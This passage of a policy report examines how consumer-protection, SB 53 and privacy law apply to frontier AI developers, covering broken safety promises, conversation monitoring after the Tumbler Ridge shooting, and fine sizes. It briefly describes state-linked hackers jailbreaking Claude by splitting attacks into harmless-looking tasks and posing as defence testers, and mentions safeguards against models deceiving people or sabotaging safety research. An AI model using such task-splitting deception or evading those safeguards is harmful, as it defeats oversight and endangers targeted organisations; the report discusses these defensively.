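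These efforts mainly target laws written for AI. California and Florida are relying on bans on deception and nuisance that apply to every business, and a president cannot cancel those bans by executive order. Congress could override them, but only with a law worded broadly enough to cover a general rule against lying to customers.

An order about how OpenAI trains its models would be more vulnerable. OpenAI could argue that one state was in effect regulating AI development for the whole country, and that a Florida judge's order might conflict with one from San Francisco. The Supreme Court made such objections harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork that affected farmers in other states. But that law applied to meat sold in California, whereas Florida wants to influence how OpenAI develops a model that people in Florida might never use.

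## Can a broken safety promise be punished as consumer deception?

A broken safety promise can be punished as consumer deception if it was specific and customers cared about it. Such a case would partly avoid the objection that one state is regulating AI development for the whole country, because the court would be holding a developer to its own words. But it is hard to show that customers care about promises on catastrophic risk, and a developer can escape most promises by openly changing its policy. No authority appears to have penalised a frontier developer for breaking its safety framework.

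### From privacy policies to safety promises

A statement, omission or practice is deceptive under Section 5 if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026). The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any customer relied on the statement.

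Privacy policies became enforceable in this way. In 1998 no general federal law required American websites to have one, but GeoCities, which hosted its members' home pages, told people who signed up that it would not share optional details, such as their income and education, without permission. The FTC alleged that it passed these details to marketers anyway. GeoCities settled the case, which was the agency's first on internet privacy. It paid no fine but accepted an order not to misrepresent how it used personal data.

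*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argues that the FTC could enforce the safety commitments seven AI companies had made at the White House four days earlier. The article reports that the FTC had brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies, most of which ended in settlements. The agency had also acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary codes on data transfers and advertising. The article acknowledges that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the AI companies leeway. But the FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer, so careful drafting doesn't always protect a company.

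In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over assurances it had given to users of Apple's Safari browser, but it was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. A first case over a safety promise would probably end with an order and no fine, as the case against GeoCities did.

### Would this work for a promise to pause?

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the framework required. Suppose that in 2024 Anthropic had reached that point, kept training and told nobody. There is no public evidence that this happened, but the example is a useful test of the three elements.

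The FTC could easily show that Anthropic had made a statement, since the policy was on its website. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency has told AI companies to keep their commitments to customers however and wherever they made them, although that warning was mainly about customers' data. But a promise is not a lie just because the company later breaks it. The FTC would have to show that Anthropic never intended to pause or, more easily, that it kept advertising the promise after breaking it.

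Whether the promise was misleading depends on what a reasonable customer would take it to mean. Most customers would probably have taken it to mean that Anthropic would stop if its tests revealed a danger it could not handle. Anthropic's lawyers could reply that the company designed the tests, judged the results, and had reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval. But the policy also said that the company would publish changes before making them, so secretly ignoring the policy would be hard to defend.

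Materiality would be the most difficult element to prove. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) argued that privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product, so claims about it may matter less to buyers than claims about price. Mufarrige heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, so his view affects which cases the agency brings. A promise to pause is even less likely to influence most purchases. Someone who pays $20 a month for help with spreadsheets would probably not cancel because the developer had skipped a test for biological weapons. Most of the people whom such a weapon would endanger are not customers, and how much the promise mattered to them does not count under deception law.

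The FTC would have a better argument about business customers. A hospital or bank may choose a developer partly for its reputation for caution. Mufarrige accepts that privacy can be a core attribute of a product if the seller advertises it as one, and the same should be true of safety. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception also presumes that express claims, and claims that significantly involve safety, are material. A developer that had marketed itself as careful for years would struggle to argue that none of its customers cared about safety.

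The strength of a case therefore depends heavily on the kind of statement. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Statement | How an investigator could check it | Strength of a deception claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Outside experts tested this model for biological risks before release" | Ask for the experts' reports and their dates | Strong |
| "Our safeguards block 98% of dangerous requests" | Compare the figure with internal test results | Strong |
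| "A person monitors every test of a dangerous model" | Check staff schedules and logs | Strong if the company still says it after the practice stops |
| "We will pause if a model crosses this threshold" | Find out who decided whether it had, and on what evidence | Moderate, and weaker if the company may revise the threshold |
| "We take safety extremely seriously" | No clear way | Weak |

The FTC has already won an order against an AI company over a false performance figure. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, which Mufarrige cites, the company had found in its own testing that the tool was right only 53.2% of the time on non-academic text. A frontier developer that misreported how often its safeguards work would be making a similar claim.

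Vague aims are much weaker grounds for a deception claim than specific promises. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. No internal document could prove this false, except perhaps one showing that OpenAI had given up the mission. California's suit has stronger grounds, because whether OpenAI's experiments ran under constant oversight is closer to a checkable fact.

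Even a successful case might not change how a company develops its models, because the company could comply by editing its website. Texas, however, is seeking a remedy that would affect development. It sued OpenAI under its deceptive trade practices law on 23 October 2026, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards were failing. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models. That would be an important change, but it goes well beyond correcting a misleading statement, so OpenAI could argue that the remedy does not fit the violation.

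### Can a developer just change the promise?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It published the new policy and argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. Anthropic could then train its next model without pausing and without deceiving anyone, because deception law requires a company's words and conduct to match, and the company may change either one.

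The change must be visible. According to DiResta, under the FTC's proposed policy on AI answers, companies could not bury a disclosure in their terms of service. By the same logic, a public announcement would probably be enough to end a promise to pause. An unannounced edit deep in a policy document would be riskier, especially if the company's sales staff kept repeating the old promise.

Even when a company changes a promise openly, the FTC has treated the old promise as still covering data that people handed over because of it. Gateway Learning, which sold reading programmes for children, had promised not to share its customers' data. It later rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data collected under the old one. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to the old data was unfair, and Gateway settled.

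A promise to pause has no close equivalent to this data. A business with a three-year contract might complain that without Anthropic's pause commitment it no longer had what it paid for, but it would have to show that the commitment was a reason it signed. Everyone else lost a safeguard they had never paid for, and consumer law offers them very little.

### California's rule on safety statements

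California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, does not require proof that a broken safety promise mattered to consumers. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it or about catastrophic risks from their models. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

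| | Section 5 deception | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | The FTC | California's attorney general |
| Must the statement matter to consumers? | Yes | No |
| Is breaking the framework itself a violation? | No, only misleading people about it | Yes |
| Penalty for a first violation | Generally none | Up to $1 million |
| Effect of openly changing the framework | The old promise mostly lapses | The company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
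| Protection for honest mistakes | None for the deception itself | Covers statements that were reasonable and made in good faith |

SB 53 is therefore a much better tool for punishing broken safety promises, but it still lets each company decide what to promise, and a weak framework is easier to comply with than a strong one. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after industry lobbying. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much in less than half an hour. The bad publicity from a confirmed violation would probably harm a developer more than the fine.

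The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, expected Attorney General Bonta to enforce the state's AI laws. But no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. The cover of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 authorizes penalties but not court orders to change how a company tests its models.

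### Complaints that developers broke their frameworks

Before SB 53, watchdog groups accused developers of breaking safety promises, with little legal effect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that critics said it had promised, and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing the company of breaking an international commitment. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and published one in August. Public pressure may have sped up the publication of both documents, but no regulator punished either company for the delay.

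The first serious complaint under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

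OpenAI replied that it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on approximate ones, which its internal experts had confirmed.

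The Midas Project has the better argument about timing. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own safety rule should resolve it before the rule becomes inconvenient, and OpenAI explained its reading only at release. But the late explanation does not prove a violation. If OpenAI's reading of the framework is reasonable, a judge might hesitate to penalize the company for following it, and the good-faith exception would help protect what OpenAI said about its compliance.

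The dispute also shows why it is hard to enforce frameworks that companies write themselves. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the test for whether it applied, and judged the result. An outsider would need evidence to challenge any of these steps, and OpenAI held most of it. Bonta's office can demand that evidence, but it would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and no public action on the complaint appears to have followed.

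### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

The main objection to punishing broken promises is that companies will make fewer of them. Suppose one developer publishes 25 precise safety commitments, and another publishes a page of good intentions. If the first has a 2% chance of missing each commitment in a given year, and the chances are independent, it has about a 40% chance of missing at least one. The second can hardly miss any, so it faces less legal risk, even though it may well be the less safe company.

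Companies might also become less open about their failures. In October 2024, Anthropic volunteered that it had completed one set of safety evaluations three days after its framework's deadline. The lapse was trivial, and reporting it was good practice. If each such admission could bring a $1 million penalty, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to keep quiet, or to write a framework without deadlines.

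Evidence from other fields gives the objection some support. Researchers at Princeton found in 2021 that privacy policies had doubled in length over twenty years, had become harder to read, and often failed to mention common tracking technologies. The FTC's cases may have encouraged defensive drafting, but new privacy laws also required companies to disclose more, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Evidence from shareholder lawsuits is more direct. In 2009, the accounting researchers Rogers and Van Buskirk examined 827 lawsuits that accused companies of misleading disclosures, and found that the companies generally gave investors less information afterwards.

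Safety frameworks have also become more flexible, but it is difficult to attribute this to liability. In April 2025, months before SB 53 passed, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its pause commitments less than two months after SB 53 made frameworks binding, so that timing fits the objection better. But Anthropic attributed the change to competition, which is plausible because a company that pauses alone can lose far more than $1 million.

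Frank warnings about AI also expose developers to legal risk. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. They rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as California, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the defendants' own statements, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go very badly. Texas likewise highlights an old remark by Sam Altman that AI will probably lead to the end of the world.

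These quotations make the companies look reckless, but they are hard to use as evidence of deception, because a developer that has publicly warned of a disaster can argue that it hid nothing. The case for deception would be stronger if the developer had given such warnings to policymakers while assuring customers that the product was harmless.

**Mandatory disclosure** is the best reply to the objection, because a company cannot avoid liability by staying silent if the law requires it to speak. A California law that took effect in 2004 required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and comply with it. SB 53 does the same for safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The nonprofits' complaint quotes one example of a required disclosure, Anthropic's statement to prospective investors that a catastrophic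 AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Anthropic had commercial reasons to leave this out, but securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe its main risks.

However, a duty to publish does not guarantee a useful document. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. It lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. If the state accepts vague frameworks, developers will have little reason to write more precise ones.

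Safe harbours, which shield companies from liability if they meet certain conditions, could reduce the penalty for candour. In 1995 Congress protected companies' financial forecasts from many shareholder lawsuits, and high-technology companies issued more forecasts the following year. SB 53's good-faith exception does something similar for statements about safety, but it does not clearly cover a company that misses one of its own deadlines and says so. A legislature could also protect developers that report a missed test within, say, 15 days and complete it promptly. It should not protect a developer that releases the model before running the test, because the results would come too late to inform the release decision.

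## Does privacy law make dangerous use harder to detect?

Privacy law could make dangerous use harder to detect, because developers find much of it by scanning and storing conversations, and the law limits both. But no privacy authority is publicly known to have weakened a frontier developer's monitoring. In the best-documented failure, OpenAI noticed the future killer about eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada but didn't tell the police, apparently because of its own policy rather than privacy law.

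### Why developers keep conversations

Monitoring usually works in stages. An automated classifier scans conversations for signs of weapons work, hacking or planned violence. If it finds any, a more capable model or a human reviews the conversation, and the company may then warn the user, close the account or contact the police.

Human review is hard to avoid because real threats are rare. Suppose 1 in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is planning serious violence, and a classifier flags 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 760 dangerous users and about 800,000 harmless ones, so about one flagged user in 1,000 would be a real threat. Many of the rest would be novelists, students or people in distress.

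A classifier can scan a message without storing it, but investigators need records to see a pattern across messages. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers it linked to the Chinese state were using its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers had split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was testing a client's defences. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts and notifying victims. This would have been very hard without records of the accounts' earlier activity.

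Someone trying to make a pathogen could also spread the work over several months. If they asked one suspicious question a week for 20 weeks and deleted each chat, a company that erased deleted chats after 30 days would have only the last four or five questions. The company might need payment details or an IP address to connect two of the same person's accounts.

### What the GDPR allows

The GDPR's duties could interfere with such an investigation, but each leaves a company some room.

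| Duty | How it could hamper detection | Room for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Collect only necessary data | The company may lack the details that link accounts | Data needed for security can count as necessary |
| Keep data only as long as necessary | Early signs may be gone when an investigation starts | There is no fixed limit, and flagged chats can justify longer storage |
| Erase data on request | A suspect could try to destroy evidence | The company can refuse if it has overriding grounds to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim |
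| Tell people how it uses their data | Dangerous users may become more careful | A general notice is enough, so the company need not warn a suspect that someone is reading their chats |

Legitimate interest is the most obvious lawful basis for routine scanning. The regulation's introductory text lists network security and the reporting of possible crimes or public security threats to the authorities in individual cases as legitimate interests. The developer's interest must be balanced against users' interests and rights, and scanning for bomb-making is much easier to justify on that test than keeping every conversation forever in case one turns out to matter.

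In practice, the "vital interests" basis usually means protecting someone's life. It suits an emergency, such as a user announcing an attack for the next morning, better than it suits daily scanning of millions of harmless people.

The legal basis for abuse monitoring is weaker for health data. A conversation about violence often reveals something about the user's mental health, and legitimate interest alone does not permit a company to process such data. The emergency exception for sensitive data applies only if the person cannot give consent. A company may therefore need a national or EU law that allows the processing for a substantial public interest. A privacy authority could challenge abuse monitoring on this ground, though none appears to have done so against a frontier developer.

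### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the account for human reviewers to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to inform the police. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a police referral. Staff had considered going to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

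Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising people it has banned, but it found this account only after her name became public. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting and later gave them the second account.

#### Did privacy law stand in the way?

Canada's federal privacy act would probably have allowed OpenAI to report her. Justice Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* contains two relevant exceptions to the need for consent:

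- A company may go to a government institution on its own initiative if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information relates to an offence someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit.
- A company may inform anyone who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. It must then tell the person concerned in writing without delay, if they are alive.

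The emergency exception is awkward in a case like this because the company would have to alert the suspect. The exception for offences doesn't require that, but in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI might have doubted that a crime was "about to" happen. British Columbia's act also has exceptions for police investigations and for threats to people's safety.

The commentary *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported* argues that the federal act "compounds the problem" despite its emergency exception. The argument has some merit, because the exceptions permit a report without requiring one. A cautious lawyer might prefer that a company not report, since a harmless novelist who is reported can complain to a privacy commissioner, while staying silent about a dangerous person does not break privacy law.

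But O'Leary cited no statute that had prevented OpenAI from making a referral. She mentioned users' privacy as something the company tries to protect, and wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. The company had loosened its criteria to cover users who don't reveal a target, a method and a date. The exceptions in the federal act had not changed, so OpenAI evidently thought they had always allowed a referral.

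O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so some of it probably came before the shooting. OpenAI could in principle have reviewed accounts it had already banned against the new standard, though it does not appear to have done so with Van Rootselaar's. The possibility of such reviews is a good argument for keeping flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones.

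#### What changed afterwards

In the letter, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. After the AI minister spoke with Sam Altman, it also agreed to include Canadian mental health and legal experts in its safety office, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. These commitments could improve detection, but they resulted from a tragedy and pressure from ministers, not from privacy enforcement.

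In a March speech, Canada's privacy commissioner addressed whether platforms should have to disclose information to prevent such tragedies (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). The commissioner did not oppose reporting, and called for protection from imminent harm with "appropriate thresholds and safeguards" for privacy.

British Columbia's privacy office asked OpenAI for its policies, its practices and details of how its applications interacted with Van Rootselaar. According to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), the company did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI is challenging that order in court. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal data in its replies, including whether those replies could influence someone's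 behaviour. In this case a privacy authority is trying to obtain safety-relevant records from a developer, which is the opposite of what critics of privacy law would expect.

Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI has cited privacy law to keep the shooter's chats secret. British Columbia sued the company in California in September, and *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chats. The company later asked the court to keep them sealed, relying partly on the province's privacy law and on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' messages.

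The judge rejected these arguments on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She called the reference to provincial law "vague", noted that the province opposed secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the US act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered most of the logs released on 8 December but withheld passages with tactical advice or guidance on making weapons. The ruling concerns court records and does not decide what OpenAI could have told the police in 2025. It does show that deletion rules had not destroyed these conversations.

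### How long developers keep conversations

The table compares terms that four developers had published by late 2025. The developers revise these terms often. An API is the interface through which businesses build a model into their own software.

| Developer | Consumer chats | Business API data | What it may keep longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed within 30 days of the user deleting them | Up to 30 days | Data it needs for security or legal reasons |
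| Anthropic | Removed within 30 days of the user deleting them | Generally up to 30 days | Flagged chats for 2 years, their safety scores for 7 years, and chats that users allow it to train on for 5 years |
| Google | Deleted after 18 months by default | 55 days for the paid Gemini API | Chats that humans have reviewed, for up to 3 years |
| xAI | Removed within 30 days of the user deleting them | 30 days | Data it needs for safety, security or legal reasons |

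These periods range from a month to seven years, so privacy law evidently leaves developers a lot of discretion. In August 2025, Anthropic extended its storage period from 30 days to five years for users who agree to training, citing better detection of misuse as one reason. The limits OpenAI described to Canada's commissioners let it keep some conversations for three years.

**Zero-retention contracts** create a bigger gap in monitoring. OpenAI, Anthropic and others offer these contracts to approved business customers, and agree not to store prompts and answers once the model has replied. The developer can still run a classifier during the conversation and refuse a dangerous request. Anthropic also keeps the classifier's results. But if investigators later learn that an account was suspicious, they cannot read its past prompts.

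Banks and hospitals want such contracts because they have confidential data, and privacy law gives them another reason. No authority is known to have forced a frontier developer to offer them. The developer knows who the customer is and can refuse a suspicious one, which reduces the risk. The risk is greater if the customer runs an app for thousands of strangers, or if someone steals the customer's access key. Dangerous use is even harder to detect with downloadable models, because the developer sees nothing when someone runs one on their own computer.

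#### The order to preserve deleted chats

In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted and data that it would have erased to comply with privacy laws. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld it in June. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention contracts, and the duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September.

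For about four months, OpenAI therefore kept many more chats than its policies allowed. This probably did little for safety, because an archive only helps detect misuse if investigators may search it. The company said it stored the chats separately and let only a small legal and security team access them, to meet its legal obligations. But the order showed that a court can override ordinary deletion for a specific reason, and courts might be able to do the same for a serious criminal investigation.

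### Who reads the conversations?

In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, in an operation called Project Lily. The contractors did not see usernames, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they could see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes revealed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live.

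OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users about this, but pointed to a help page after the story came out. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers for users who switch on the relevant setting, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

Project Lily was meant to improve ChatGPT's answers, so restricting it would not directly weaken the search for dangerous users. But the duty to tell people about human readers applies to both activities. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient could not identify them. A company that removes names before review must therefore still give notice.

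A clear notice should make dangerous use only slightly harder to detect. OpenAI had already announced in August 2025 that reviewers might read conversations in which someone planned to hurt others, and that it might tell the police about an imminent threat. Some dangerous users will be more careful after reading this, and a few may give up. Monitoring that relied on secrecy would be unreliable anyway, since one leak can end the secrecy.

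OpenAI also said in that announcement that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The company chose this limit on reporting, so changing privacy law would not by itself remove it.

### Can monitoring reveal less about users?

Several methods let a developer look for misuse without having employees read through everyone's conversations.

Real-time classifiers check a conversation as it happens, so they work even if the company stores nothing. Anthropic tested one such system in early 2025 with 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get around Claude's safeguards. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. The system increased computing use by about 24%. Reconstructing an attacker's past activity would still require stored records.

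**Automated summaries** look for patterns across many users. Anthropic's tool Clio, which the company described in December 2024, works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. The system groups similar summaries together.
3. A model describes each group, and the system discards groups that are too small to hide individuals.
4. Analysts read the descriptions instead of the conversations.

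Clio identified the correct topics with 94% accuracy in a test on nearly 20,000 artificial chats, compared with 5% for random guessing. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam, although their individual conversations had looked harmless. But its summaries are better suited to finding campaigns than individuals, because discarding small groups to protect privacy would also tend to hide a lone person working on a pathogen.

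Coded identifiers help link conversations from the same user. OpenAI asks businesses that use its API to send a scrambled code for each of their users in place of a name or email address. If dangerous requests keep arriving with the same code, OpenAI can block that user without knowing who they are. This works only if the business gives each person a stable code, and a user can evade it by signing up again.

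Masking hides names and addresses from human reviewers. OpenAI says it runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter before contractors see them, but according to Constantin, OpenAI itself warns on its own page that the filter can miss unusual identifiers, especially when there is little context. OpenAI reported high scores for its masking tool to Canada's commissioners, but those scores came from artificial text, and real chats are messier. A memory summary can also identify someone even if the filter catches every name.

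To report someone to the police, a company using any of these methods must at some point learn who they are. The most promising arrangement would store identities separately and unlock one only after two reviewers agree that the threat is serious. Van Rootselaar's case would have reached that stage, because reviewers were already considering a referral, but the decision would still have depended on OpenAI's threshold.

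### Has enforcement ever weakened detection?

The closest precedent comes from messaging apps. In December 2020, a change in EU law extended strict confidentiality rules to services such as Facebook Messenger. These rules have no general exception for legitimate interests, so Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU for child sexual abuse material. According to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects reports of such material, reports linked to the EU then fell by more than half within months. The EU passed a temporary exemption for such scanning in July 2021.

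This is good evidence that privacy law can weaken detection quickly and severely when it has no suitable exception. But it was a change in legislation rather than an enforcement action, and the rules protect messages between people. They probably don't cover a conversation with a chatbot, since only one person is involved. It is less clear whether they cover an AI agent that reads someone's email.

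No similar case is known at a frontier developer. The actions in Italy, Ireland and Canada targeted training data, privacy notices, age checks and false statements about people. None is known to have required a developer to scan less for weapons or hacking, or to erase flagged conversations. Canadian privacy regulators even criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT before dealing with known risks.

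The public record could miss some effects. A company would rarely announce that it had dropped a monitoring tool on its lawyers' advice, and outsiders would not notice an investigation that failed because the logs were gone. But developers have an interest in blaming privacy law for failures, and OpenAI did not do so after Tumbler Ridge, even though it had a strong reason to.

So far the conflict is only potential, and regulators could make it less likely. The European Data Protection Board could state that developers may keep conversations flagged for biological weapons or serious hacking for, say, two years, as Anthropic already does with flagged chats. In return, it could require developers to restrict access, record who reads each conversation, and delete false alarms early. False alarms would make up about 999 of every 1,000 flagged accounts, based on the figures in the earlier example.

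## Do fines, delays and legal precedents change what developers build?

Fines have so far been too small and too uncertain to change which models frontier developers build or when they release them. Regional bans delayed some products in some countries but did not slow the training of new models. In June 2026, the US government got Anthropic to take two models off the market within a day, but it used export controls rather than privacy or consumer law.

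### How large are the penalties?

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and by the end of September it was running at about $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). The table compares several actual and possible penalties with that revenue.

| Penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI needs to take in this much |
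|---|---|---|
| California's maximum if a judge counts 80 losses of control | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
| Maximum for a first violation of SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| Italy's fine, since annulled | €15 million | 3 hours |
| Maximum GDPR fine, on 2026 revenue of about $35 billion | $1.4 billion | 10 days |
| Oregon's demand | $2.035 billion | 15 days |
| California's maximum if a judge counts a million misleading messages | $5 billion | 5 weeks |

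OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it would have to pay a fine out of its investors' money. Comparing these penalties with its revenue therefore makes them look a little too easy to pay. But investors who can tolerate a loss of that size could probably tolerate the maximum GDPR fine too, since the fine equals about 12 days of losses at that rate.

Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus. If Anthropic's 2026 revenue is $50 billion, the maximum GDPR fine would be $2 billion, or 0.25% of those commitments.

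Fines are also unlikely. PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines that European authorities have announced since 2018. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court agreed that Amazon had broken the law but annulled its €746 million fine because the regulator had not assessed whether the company was negligent. noyb says Ireland has collected 0.6% of the fines it imposed on large companies, partly because appeals are pending.

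The 1.3% figure covers all kinds of cases, many of them minor, so a frontier developer that breaks the law probably faces a higher risk of being fined. The question is whether that risk is high enough to affect a launch.

#### Is it worth launching a month early?

Delaying a new model by a month to fix a privacy problem could cost OpenAI about $180 million. Its monthly revenue was about $1.1 billion higher in the third quarter than in the second, and Dina reports that new models, price cuts and AI agents drove the growth. This estimate assumes that new models brought in a third of the increase and that running them cost half of what they brought in.

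The expected cost of launching early is the probability of a fine multiplied by its size:

| Chance of a fine | Size of the fine | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | €15 million (about $17 million) | $0.2 million |
| 1.3% | $1.4 billion | $18 million |
| 10% | $1.4 billion | $140 million |
| 50% | $1.4 billion | $700 million |

On these assumptions, OpenAI should delay only if it thinks the chance of the maximum fine is above about 13%. The maximum is therefore large enough to matter, but authorities rarely impose fines close to it. The largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion against Meta, is still under appeal.

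A month's delay may also cost a developer much more than $180 million, because customers who switch to a rival may not come back. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this will not slow down to avoid a fine of 4% of its turnover.

Even if a large fine were likely, it would push OpenAI to fix the privacy problem, not to make its models safer in general. The company could hire more lawyers, finish its impact assessment sooner and launch on the original date. It would have no extra reason to spend the month testing for biological risks.

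Companies sometimes yield to regulators when little money is at stake. Meta stopped training on Brazilians' posts under threat of a trivial daily fine, and the Cross-Border Data Forum argues that OpenAI changed ChatGPT in Italy "not because of a fine but because a regulator forced the issue". In both cases the authority could stop the company from doing something it wanted to do, and that power seems to influence companies much more than the fines do.

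### Why penalties deter extreme harm too little

Raising the maximum fine would help only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that is too dangerous and then spend too little on safety.

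In general, a company with assets W that causes harm H pays at most the smaller of the two, min(H, W). In Shavell's model the company chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The best choice for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × H

A company that must pay for any harm it causes, and doesn't mind risk, instead minimises:

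x + p(x) × min(H, W)

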